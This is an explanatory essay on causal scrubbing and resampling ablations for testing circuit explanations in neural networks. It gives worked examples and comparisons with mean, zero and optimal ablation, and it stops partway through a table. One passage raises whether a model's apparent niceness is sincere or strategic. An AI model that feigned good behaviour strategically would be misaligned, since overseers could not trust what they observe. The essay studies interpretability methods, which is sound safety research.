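# Resampling ablations and causal scrubbing: what a passed test explains and what it leaves as a statistic

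## What these tests check and what counts as a statistical explanation

Causal scrubbing is a way to test explanations of how a neural network produces some behaviour. Researchers write down which parts of the network matter for the behaviour and what information each part carries. They then swap the network's internal values between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measure how well the network still performs. A single swap of this kind is called a resampling ablation. Both methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned.

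### What a mechanistic claim is

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The intermediate numbers that one part of the network computes while processing an input are that part's activation. Activations change from input to input, while the weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same.

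Researchers can draw the whole calculation as a computational graph, in which each node is a computation and each edge connects a result to a later computation that uses it. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the nodes are often attention heads. Each head collects information from earlier positions in the text and adds it to a running total that later layers use. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or exchange one head's contribution without editing the other terms of the sum.

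If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, many models give "Dalloway" a high probability as the next token. This describes the models' behaviour. A mechanistic claim also names the parts of the model that produce it. Here the standard claim involves an induction head, which copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the circuit (the small part of the graph that carries out the computation) as one component that matches the repeated token and another that copies its successor. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, spelled out the steps in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post in which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the method. A head in an early layer records, at the position of "Dalloway", that the previous token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a head in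 a later layer finds the position with that record and raises the probability of the token there.

The behaviour can be real even if this claim about it is wrong. Perhaps the model predicts "Dalloway" only because that name often follows "Mrs" in its training text, or the later head compares several tokens rather than one. All of these accounts fit the sentence equally well, but they imply different results when someone alters the network's activations.

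### Why researchers wanted a test

Before causal scrubbing, research groups mostly backed such claims with evidence from methods they devised themselves, and Redwood Research reviewed some of it. Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-2 stores facts. When they changed the activations they had singled out, the model behaved as though an altered fact were true. Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence about induction heads. Nanda and Lieberum studied a small network that had learned modular addition. Its loss rose sharply when they deleted the frequencies they thought it relied on, but deleting other frequencies at random had no effect.

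Each of these experiments is sensible, but it is hard to know how much each establishes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a later finding by Hase and colleagues that the place where Meng's technique locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of causal scrubbing, and Shlegeris discuss a more general mistake, in which researchers intervene on a mechanism, see an effect, and conclude that they know how the model computes something. They have found part of how the model computes it, and often nobody asks how large a part.

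To evaluate a published explanation, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth, and then use judgement. That is slow, and it gets worse with bigger models, subtler behaviours and larger teams. Redwood Research wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property that a program should always have and a computer generates many test cases to check it.

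### Loss and ablation

Any such check needs a measure of performance, usually the loss, which grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was 50% and about 0.11 if it was 90%. Researchers average the loss over a dataset distribution, meaning the inputs under study and how often each kind occurs. The choice of dataset matters because a claim that holds on ordinary web text may fail on computer code.

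An ablation replaces a component's activation with another value to test whether the model's behaviour depends on that component. For example, the activation might be a single number that equals 2, 4 and 9 on the three inputs of a tiny dataset.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 on every input.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over the dataset, here 5.
- Resampling ablation uses the component's activation on another input drawn from the dataset, so on the first input the 2 might become a 4 or a 9.

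The choice can change an experiment's result, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* says researchers often leave it implicit.

Resampling can also test claims about what information a component processes, which the other two ablations handle badly. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noted in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the Redwood posts, that ablations are naturally suited to showing which components matter for a behaviour, and not what information each component processes. With resampling, the experimenter can choose which other inputs to draw from. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. The claim that a node detects whether the input is an even number implies that the node's activation on one even input should work just as well for any other even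 input. If the output changes after the swap, the node was carrying something besides evenness.

A permitted swap is an exchange that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the literature on causal abstraction, a wider theory of such experiments, calls this an interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps together, working back from the output to the input, and gives one number for the whole hypothesis.

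### Statistics and derivations

A shopper who has found a shop's shelves full on 95 of a hundred mornings can predict tomorrow's shelves fairly well, but can't tell from that record what a strike at the depot would do. The manager knows that a lorry comes at four, that two people unpack it before opening time, and that it is late about one morning in twenty. From this the manager can work out both the 95% and the effect of a strike.

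The shopper has a statistical explanation, an account that takes a measured distribution or correlation as given. For a neural network, the equivalent of the manager's knowledge is a derivation from the weights. For example, a network might have a single unit that outputs max(0, wx), where w is a positive weight and the input x follows the standard bell curve. If we set w to 1, run the unit a million times and average the outputs, we get about 0.40. We can instead calculate the average with an integral, which gives w/√(2π), or 0.399 when w is 1. The formula also shows, without any runs, that doubling the weight doubles the average. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, does something similar for much larger networks with random weights, estimating the average output without running the model.

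Resampling falls on the shopper's side of this distinction. If we replace this morning's shelves with those of another morning, picked at random, the shopper still finds them full 95% of the time. This shows that it makes no difference which morning it is, but the test doesn't involve the deliveries. A resampling ablation likewise takes its replacement values from activations that the network really produced, so the values already follow whatever pattern those activations have, and the experimenter need not know where that pattern came from.

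Not every statistic needs a derivation, though. Even the integral above took the bell curve as given. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, uses the example of GPT-2 completing "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason lies in American political history, which is not in the weights, so for the network the completion is an empirical regularity, a pattern to accept as a brute fact about the training data. The critique then raises the question of where such acceptance should stop. "The model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" is also a measurable pattern, but accepting it as a brute fact means giving up on finding out whether the niceness is sincere or strategic.

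### Where causal scrubbing came from, and its later use

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022 in a main post and three supporting posts, with eight authors. The work grew partly out of a study by Wang, Conmy and Variengien of how GPT-2 works out which of two people a sentence should end with. It also drew on ARC's work on what ARC calls heuristic explanations. These are arguments that later arguments can overturn, unlike correct mathematical proofs. An example is the usual argument for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The argument treats the primes as if they were scattered at random with their known density, which makes the expected number of such pairs infinite. It is convincing, but it would fail if somebody found a hidden pattern in the primes that prevented such pairs. Redwood Research thought that explanations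 of neural networks would have to be of this sort, so a hypothesis that scores well could still be overturned if somebody pointed out a mechanism it missed.

Buck Shlegeris, another of the eight authors, later reviewed the work in a comment under the post, speaking only for himself. He still considered its measure of explanation quality the most reasonable one by far. He thought its core contribution was "to produce negative results about interpretability". Those results led Redwood to drop interpretability research within months. He was glad it did, and wished the group had never taken it up. He thought so few people had built on the method because it was fairly annoying to implement, it made researchers' explanations look bad, and people in the field did not much care about checking whether their explanations were faithful.

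On the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall applying the method to various explanations people had proposed over the years and being shaken by how poorly they scored. Greenblatt's own work, most of it unpublished, was similarly discouraging. When he tried to find out how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was", he found many small heuristics and corrections that he saw no easy way to write down.

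Low scores might mean that the explanations are bad or that the test is too harsh. Nanda worried from the start that the method set the bar too high for what counts as a genuine circuit. But a researcher who replied to Shlegeris's review had written a separate implementation and tried it on published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Since a good explanation of a simple enough network can score well, the test's harshness is less likely to account for every low score, though this is weaker evidence about tests on large language models.

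Causal scrubbing has lasted better as a reference point than as a routine test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws heavily on causal scrubbing but says that its own circuits are not fully faithful by that measure. In early results, the requirement that the supposedly irrelevant parts tolerate resampling was by itself much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and the paper validates its circuits with mean ablation.

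*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of the formal tests it compares, less strict than two versions of causal abstraction. I think causal scrubbing can be hard for honest explanations of a messy network to pass and still let some wrong or shallow ones through.

Two questions remain. The first is whether a claim can pass while the regularity behind the behaviour stays unexplained, as the shopper's 95% does. The second is what the measured fraction means when a hypothesis recovers, say, 80% of a model's performance. A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote that they could not say what such numbers meant.

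## Writing a claim as permitted swaps and running the test

A score such as 80% depends on which behaviour the researcher is trying to explain, which swaps the hypothesis permits and how the test combines them. Most of the researcher's work is writing the hypothesis precisely enough for a computer to derive the swaps from it.

### The behaviour

The behaviour to be explained must be an average, so the researcher picks a dataset D and a function f that returns one number for each input x, then tries to explain the mean of f(x) over D. To explain why a model predicts well, the researcher builds f from the model, the correct label and the loss function, so that f(x) is the model's loss on x. A narrower question needs a narrower dataset. For example, to study how a model repeats pairs of tokens, a researcher could use only prompts that contain some pair AB and end in A, with B as the expected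 next token.

Putting the loss inside f also leaves less for the hypothesis to explain, as *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) points out. A part of the network that only moves probability from one wrong token to another doesn't change a language model's loss, so the hypothesis can leave it out. Path patching, the method in that paper, is a simpler relative of causal scrubbing that tests only which routes through a network matter.

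### The hypothesis

A hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a computational graph of f. The researcher may draw it in any way that gives the same result as f on every input in D.
- I is the interpretation graph, a simpler graph whose nodes compute features a person can state, such as "is the first number above 3?"
- c is a map that sends each node of I to its own node in G. If an arrow joins two nodes in I, an arrow must also join their counterparts in G. The input of I goes to the input of G, and the output to the output.

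Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that predicts a true-or-false label from three numbers, z1, z2 and z3. Its nodes A, B and C feed a node D, which gives the answer. In the interpretation, A′ is whether z1 is above 3, B′ is whether z2 is above 3, and D′ is whether at least one of these is true. The map sends A′ to A, B′ to B and D′ to D. No node of the interpretation corresponds to C, which amounts to claiming that C doesn't matter for this behaviour. The interpretation doesn't use z3 either.

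The map pairs up nodes but doesn't specify how A encodes "true", which could be a large number, a small one or a pattern across hundreds of numbers. The test therefore checks only whether inputs that give A′ the same value are interchangeable at A, which is a weaker claim than "A represents whether z1 is above 3". Redwood Research thought this was enough for a meaningful test of the hypotheses it cared about, while accepting that some wrong ones would pass.

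The interpretation need not be a correct way to do the task. If the rule in I sometimes disagrees with the label, the hypothesis implies that the network makes mistakes on those inputs.

A researcher can also choose how much detail to commit to. A single node for "z1 or z2 is above 3" describes the same function as the three nodes A′, B′ and D′, but it involves no claim about A and B separately, so it permits fewer swaps. If a researcher claims that every detail of every part matters, the hypothesis permits no swaps and scores 100% by definition. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis permitted many swaps that could have lowered it.

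### The permitted swaps

One kind of swap exchanges activations between inputs that agree on the claimed feature. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. The same is true of D, because D′ is true for both inputs, but not of B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

The other kind of swap replaces whatever supposedly doesn't matter, such as C's activation, with its value on any input in the dataset. The same applies to single connections. A should depend only on z1, so the values of z2 and z3 that reach A can come from any input, even though the z2 that reaches B must leave B′ unchanged.

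Redwood Research compares a hypothesis to an "intervention blacklist" because every swap the hypothesis doesn't rule out is allowed. Many other circuit tests disturb only the parts outside the circuit. According to *Causal Abstraction*, the experimenter in causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit.

A researcher could try the swaps one at a time instead of all together, and if the hypothesis is true, none of them should matter. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post that tried the method on small artificial graphs, one of the method's inventors described combining them as an attempt to derive the most aggressive prediction that follows from the hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis may be false even if the prediction succeeds, since true predictions can follow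 from false hypotheses.

### The run

The procedure works back from the output to the input:

1. Draw a reference input from D at random and begin at the output node.
2. Look at each node of G that feeds the current node. If it has a counterpart in I, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the current input on that counterpart's value. Move to that node, treat the new input as the current one, and repeat this step until you reach the input of the graph.
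3. If some of the nodes that feed the current node have no counterpart, draw one random input from D for all of them and use their activations on it.
4. Compute each node from the activations collected in this way, ending with f.
5. Repeat the whole process with many reference inputs and average the results.

If f is the loss, this average is the scrubbed loss, which the researcher compares with the original model's loss.

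Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". D′ is true on this input, so the procedure draws another input on which D′ is true, say (8, 0, 4). There, A′ is true and B′ is false, so the procedure draws an input for A whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and an input for B whose second number is 3 or less, such as (9, 2, 5). A takes its first number from (4, 9, 1) and the other two from a random input, perhaps (2, 7, 6), so it runs on (4, 7, 6). B takes its second number from (9, 2, 5) and the other two from its own random input, perhaps (1, 8, 3), so it runs on (1, 2, 3). C runs on a separate random input. D combines the three activations, and f compares D's answer with the original label.

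The network has never processed this mixture, but if the hypothesis is right, D should still output "true", because A carries a "true", B carries a "false" and nothing else affects D.

The procedure drew (8, 0, 4) to give A′ and B′ a pair of values that really occurs together, although none of the numbers in that input reached the network. If the procedure picked the two values separately, both could be false even though D′ had to be true.

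Chan and colleagues describe the same algorithm in terms of probability. At every node of the interpretation, the values that arrive together have the same joint distribution as on ordinary data. Suppose a feature is true on 30% of the dataset. It will be true on 30% of reference inputs, and for each of these the algorithm draws a random input where it is also true. The new input is therefore a random draw from the whole dataset, and the same reasoning applies at the next node. Many ways of mixing inputs would satisfy this condition. Causal scrubbing uses the one with maximum entropy, the most random mixture the condition allows.

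### A model with three bits

We can work out a score by hand for a smaller model. Its input is three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 otherwise, and the model is always right. We let f(x) be 1 when the model's answer matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. The average of f is the model's accuracy, which is 100% before any swaps.

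One claim about this model is that bits one and two matter and bit three does not. Another is that only bit one matters. If the reference input is 101, its label is 1, and the two claims permit these replacements:

| Replacement input | Model's answer | Permitted if bits one and two matter | Permitted if only bit one matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 101 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 110 | 0 | no | yes |
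| 111 | 0 | no | yes |
| any that starts with 0 | 0 or 1 | no | no |

Under the claim about bits one and two, the replacement is 100 or 101. The model answers 1 either way, which matches the label. Changing the third bit never changes the answer for the other seven reference inputs either, so the accuracy stays at 100%.

If only bit one mattered, all four inputs that start with 1 would be acceptable swaps. The model answers 1 on two of them and 0 on the other two, so it matches the label half the time. The same is true for every other reference input, so accuracy falls to 50%. An estimate from 10,000 random draws would usually be within a percentage point of 50%.

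The 50% score is what a coin toss would give, even though the model does use bit one. Finding only one of the two bits does not raise the score above chance, because one bit alone carries no information about whether the two bits differ.

This model has no intermediate steps that a hypothesis could get wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested a graph that does, which adds four digits in a fixed order and always gets the right total. It compared 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added. The correct hypothesis had a squared error of 0, and shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2. Exchanging the two digits that the graph adds first made no difference, since 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. Other exchanges raised the error, and it grew with the number of steps that the hypothesis got wrong.

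Suppose a node adds the first and second digits, but the hypothesis pairs it with the sum of the first and third. The procedure will then swap in inputs whose first and third digits have the same sum as before, but whose second digit can differ. The node passes on the wrong subtotal, and the final answer is usually wrong too.

### Expanding the graph into a tree

In the example with A, B and C, A received z1 = 4 and B received z1 = 1. This can't happen in a normal run, where both nodes read the same input. Causal scrubbing makes it possible by, in effect, expanding the graph into a tree in which each path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. Replacing a node's activation then means changing all the copies that lead into that node.

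Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show the expansion for a network with two layers, f0 and f1. Each layer also has a skip connection, which carries its input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Written out in full, the network computes

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x.

The input appears four times because there are four paths. The tree version gives each appearance its own name:

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

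If all four copies are equal, the result is the same as before. A researcher can test whether f1 uses what f0 computes by changing x3 and leaving the other copies alone.

For example, let f0 double its input and let f1 square its input. With x = 1, the network gives 3² + 3 = 12. If we set only x3 to 5, f1 receives 10 + 1 = 11 and the result is 121 + 3 = 124. If we replaced f0's output everywhere, the result would be 121 + 11 = 132. The extra 8 comes from the path straight from f0 to the output, which has nothing to do with whether f1 uses f0. Without the tree, the experiment would mix this direct effect with the effect through f1.

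The number of paths doubles with each layer of this kind. Ten layers have 1,024 paths, and thirty have more than a billion. The recursion follows one path at a time and continues only through nodes that appear in the interpretation, so the procedure never has to build the whole tree. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how detailed the interpretation is. Redwood Research combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run in its most detailed test of a small model that checks whether brackets balance. Forty-two of them went to one attention head, one for each position in the sequence.

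In the worst case, the computation required still grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, as the developers acknowledged in the discussion under their post. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls the method impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses for this reason. The paper's own algorithm, ACDC, searches for circuits automatically. It removes a connection if doing so does not make the hypothesis score much worse by the standard of causal scrubbing. ACDC tests only whether connections matter, not what information they carry, so each hypothesis is quick to test, though there may be very many connections to try.

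### Shared or separate random inputs

A claim that several parts don't matter leaves open whether they should all take their activations from the same random input. In Redwood Research's version, unimportant nodes that feed the same node share a random input, and those that feed different nodes get different ones. If every unimportant node got its own input, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. For example, an attention layer would receive one random input if it were drawn as a single node, but twelve if it were drawn as twelve heads.

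Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same random input for all the unimportant paths in a run. One of their reasons is that several components of a network may do the same job. Suppose three components each output the same value, either −1 or 1, and a later node takes the average. With one random input the average is −1 or 1, as usual, but with three separate inputs it might be 1/3, a value that never occurs in normal runs and that the rest of the network may handle strangely.

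Another reason to share inputs is that paths can cancel. If one path carries x and another carries −x, their sum is always zero, so it seems fair to call the pair unimportant. The sum stays at zero only if both paths receive the same input. Sharing also saves computation, since the software can calculate a repeated term just once.

Using separate inputs for the unimportant parts permits more swaps and so tests a stronger claim, that even the relations among those parts make no difference. A shared input better matches the claim that a group of components is unimportant as a whole. The researcher should report which was used along with the result, because the same informal claim can get a different score under each choice.

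### Rewriting a component

The parts of a network that a programmer would name are often the wrong units for a hypothesis. A researcher might think that only some heads in a layer matter, or only one direction in an activation. G can be any graph that gives the same results as f, so the researcher can split a component into pieces that add up to the original and make a separate claim about each. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mention splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from the average. The average is the same for every input, so swapping it changes nothing, and the researcher can then test whether the deviation matters.

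The most useful rewrite splits a component's output m(x) into a predicted value and a remainder:

m(x) = p(x) + (m(x) − p(x)).

Here p is the researcher's formula for what the component computes. The hypothesis is that p(x) matters and the remainder does not. Suppose p predicts 7 on some input and the component outputs 7.3, which leaves a remainder of 0.3. If the remainder on another input is −0.2, the test runs the network with 6.8 instead of 7.3. Such swaps do little harm if the formula captures everything the network relies on, but they destroy any important information the formula misses, because that information is in the remainder.

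Chan and colleagues warn that rewriting the model's graph seems innocuous but is among the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. The rewritten graph only has to give the same results on the dataset. A lookup table of the model's answers qualifies, and so does the constant zero if the model's loss is zero on every input. A hypothesis about either could score perfectly without including anything inside the network. To prevent this, the rewritten graph has to keep the components that the researcher wants to explain.

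### Features without exact matches

Causal scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs on which the feature has exactly the same value, which is awkward for continuous features. If a component tracks the share of a text that is in capital letters, texts with 31.2% and 31.3% ought to be nearly interchangeable, but the procedure doesn't allow the swap. Redwood Research recognised that requiring exact matches was inconsistent with accepting hypotheses that preserved performance imperfectly.

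The group experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, which allows swaps between close matches. This also makes it possible to search for good hypotheses with gradient descent. Some conceptual problems remained open, including how to combine two hypotheses. A simpler remedy is often to split the component into a prediction and a remainder, then keep the predicted value in place and swap only the remainder. This avoids having to find two inputs with the same share of capitals.

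Another problem arises when a feature is so specific that only one text in the dataset has it. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A dataset of web pages probably contains only one such text. The published algorithm lets an input match itself, so it will replace the activation with an identical copy. The output can't change, so the hypothesis looks perfect on that text even though it hasn't been tested there. Writing new texts with the same names in the same places can get around this, but drawing more samples from the existing dataset won't help.

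## What resampling preserves and what it removes

A researcher who calls a component unimportant can mean several things, and resampling tests only one of them.

### The claim that resampling tests

When researchers test whether a component is unimportant, they don't mean that nothing later in the network uses its output. If that were true, they could replace the output with an enormous number, or with the error value that a computer returns for 0/0, without changing the network's behaviour. Redwood Research points out that in practice such a replacement would destroy the behaviour.

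Redwood's version is weaker because it allows the behaviour to depend on the distribution of the component's activations (which values occur and how often), but not on which input produced them. Replacing the component's activation with one from a random input tests this directly. Over many runs, the component still takes its usual values at their usual rates, but those values are no longer related to the correct answer. The explanation takes the distribution itself as given.

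### An activation that only needs the right size

Suppose a model outputs s × a², where s is a signal that depends on the input and a is an activation that is randomly +1 or −1, independently of s. Since a² is always 1, the model outputs s.

Mean ablation sets a to 0, the average of +1 and −1. The output is then 0 on every input, which makes a look essential. Resampling replaces a with the +1 or −1 from another input, so a² is still 1 and the output is still s. The claim that a carries no relevant information therefore passes the resampling test with a perfect score.

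This is the right result for Redwood's intended claim, because the sign of a doesn't affect the answer. But the output is correct only if a has size 1. If a were 2, the output would be four times too large.

The test also doesn't show why the size of a is always 1. An earlier layer might rescale a to that size on every possible input, or the dataset might leave out the inputs on which a is larger. The score is 100% either way, but a model without the rescaling could fail badly on new inputs.

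### What survives when all the swaps happen together

A single swap clearly preserves the component's distribution. Causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once, and two mathematical results about the tree version of the interpretation describe what remains afterwards.

**Each node's inputs keep their joint distribution.** In the previous section's example of a feature that is true on 30% of the dataset, each new input, taken by itself, was an ordinary random draw. The input assigned to each node is also an ordinary random draw. Every replacement agrees with that input on the relevant feature, so the values that arrive at the node are the ones the interpretation would compute on the assigned input. These values therefore have their ordinary joint distribution.

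**Everything else is as random as possible.** Among the mixtures that meet this condition, causal scrubbing uses the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random draw is. In the three-bit model from the previous section, an ordinary run has 3 bits of entropy because the model and the label use the same input, drawn from eight equally likely ones. If the hypothesis is that only bits one and two matter, the replacement's third bit is drawn independently, which raises the entropy to 4 bits. If the hypothesis is that only bit one matters, two bits are drawn independently and the entropy is 5 bits.

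The proof starts at the output and passes through one node at a time. Let x be the values that arrive at a node, y the value the node computes from them, and z the values on the other branches at that stage. Because x determines y,

H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − I(x; z | y).

Here H is entropy, and I(x; z | y) is the information that x and z share beyond what y gives. H(x) and H(y) are fixed because the arriving values must keep their joint distribution. The previous step showed that H(y, z) is already as large as it can be. The total is therefore highest when I(x; z | y), which can't be negative, is zero. It is zero in causal scrubbing because the draw of the input that determines x depends only on y. If there are finitely many possible inputs, no other distribution reaches the same maximum.

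Once the same term is zero, the swaps have removed everything two branches share except what the claimed features carry. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A carries whether a text is in French and component B carries whether it is a question. Both components also respond to how formal the text is, which the researcher has not noticed, and half the texts of every kind are formal. In an ordinary run, A and B receive the same text, so the formality they respond to always matches. After the swaps, each still receives a formal text half the time, but the formality of their texts matches only half the time.

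Causal scrubbing removes every correlation that the researcher left out of the hypothesis, except those among unimportant parts that share a random input. In a comment under the Redwood Research post, one of the method's authors described the score as showing how good the model would be without the removed correlations. If a later layer relies on A and B agreeing, the loss will usually rise and the researcher will learn that the hypothesis is missing something. But losing a correlation can sometimes improve the score.

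### The case against zero and mean ablation

Redwood Research objects that zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model from the one under study. The hypothesis being tested is about information the current model uses, but setting an activation to a constant shows what happens when the component is removed.

Replacing a component's activations with their mean may give later layers a value they never normally receive. If the activations lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which no input produces, so training never shaped how later layers respond to it.

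The measured effect can then be positive or negative. Suppose a model predicts numbers, and fixing an unimportant component at its mean raises every prediction by 1. If the right answer is 10 and the model predicts 11, the error doubles and the component looks useful. If the model predicts 9, the error vanishes and the component looks harmful. A random draw avoids this because the component keeps the values that later layers learned to handle.

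Replacing an activation with a constant also removes variation that the model may depend on. Suppose a network has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero so that the network learns to work without them. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. If M2's average activation is 0, zero and mean ablation are the same, and both trigger the switch to M3. Performance hardly changes, so a researcher wrongly concludes that M2 does nothing. Resampling instead gives M2 a normal-looking value from the wrong input, so the network doesn't switch to M3 and performance falls.

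This example is somewhat unrealistic, but it illustrates a real disagreement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, think that dropout makes zero ablation more accurate, because later layers have learned to treat a zero as "no information". They want to know the best performance a model could have achieved without the component, and by that standard M2 is dispensable. Redwood's question seems better for a mechanistic explanation, since an account that left out M2 would describe a computation the network does not normally perform. Li and Janson's question would be more useful to someone who wants to shrink the network.

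### The case against resampling

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network either processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a contradictory mixture absent from its training. Resampling does both, and the score combines their effects.

Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were removed, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead carries its activation from the other input, the classifier confidently picks the wrong label. The loss is then 4.6 if it gives the right label 1%, and infinite if it gives it 0%, but only 0.69 of that loss reflects the missing information.

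Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They usually start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss. Resampling, for instance, uses many different values, and its average loss is the average of the losses those values would give as constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

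Two small models show how the methods differ. One is the s × a² model from above, with s = 3. The other outputs s + a, where a is again +1 or −1 at random.

| Ablation | Replacement for a | Average squared change in s × a² | Average squared change in s + a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or zero | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Resampling | +1 or −1 at random | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal | best constant | 0 (with +1 or −1) | 1 (with 0) |

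For s + a, resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation, because it removes the true value and then adds an unrelated one. The mean is the best constant in this case. Li and Janson note that this is true in general for squared error when the rest of the network is linear in the activation. If a is squared, the response is no longer linear, and the mean becomes the worst choice in the table. So neither mean ablation nor resampling is always the harsher test.

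The gap is large in a real network. Li and Janson ablated 156 components of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. They measured how far each ablation moved the model's output from the original. For the median component, optimal ablation had 33% of the effect of mean ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 11% of the effect of zero ablation. They attribute the whole excess over optimal ablation to spoofing, since the best constant carries no information about the input and still does less damage.

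That conclusion is a little too strong if the aim is to learn which mechanism the model uses. Li and Janson acknowledge that a constant chosen to lower the loss may activate a mechanism the model did not use for the task before. They think it unlikely that a model has many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task. But the M3 module is one, and training with dropout encourages such mechanisms.

Many circuit studies reduce spoofing in another way, by taking the replacement from a matched prompt instead of a random one. For IOI, the matched prompt could be the same sentence with different names. Most of the words are the same, so the network receives fewer contradictions. Li and Janson consider this perhaps the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist. But someone has to write the pairs for each task, and some tasks may have no good ones. The replacement also retains whatever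 the two prompts have in common, so a component that carries only shared information will look unimportant.

### How much the choice changes a circuit's score

When researchers test a circuit, they usually keep its components and ablate everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices this requires, including what replacement value to use, whether to replace whole components or single connections, and which positions in the text to ablate. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all six choices the same way.

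The paper then retests the published IOI circuit. The score compares how far the right name's logit (the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) exceeds the wrong name's in the circuit and in the full model. The circuit's discoverers used mean ablation on whole components and got 87%. Other combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, where the gap is larger in the circuit than in the full model, or below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for single connections the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing single connections instead of whole components raised the scores substantially. The discoverers' claim was about particular connections at particular positions, and the combination closest to it had a median score well over 100%.

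In another test, the language model Pythia 2.8B had to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model left accuracy at about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. Resampling left it at 0%, because the replacement prompt always named a player of a different sport and the model answered for that player. If the three sports were equally common, a prompt drawn at random from the dataset would name a player of the right sport about a third of the time, so the 0% comes from the choice of prompt pairs.

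The paper's clearest case is a tiny transformer whose workings are known because a program called Tracr compiled it from code. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can be left out under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy.

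An earlier comparison tested three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling. They appeared to fail. When the paper tested them against the resampling circuit instead, with all three ablating single connections, they recovered it perfectly.

The positions are like the size of a in the s × a² model. The network needs them, but they don't vary, so resampling can't detect the need. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to explain. For IOI, the paper recommends zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given.

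These differences would matter less if every ablation at least ranked circuits in the same order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on 14 tasks. They started from a known circuit for each task and exchanged some of its parts for others, which gave them many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how close its output probabilities stayed to the full model's under a given ablation. On new prompts, they then measured behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score had the worse behaviour. For the four tasks in ordinary language models, the shares of misranked pairs were:

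| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
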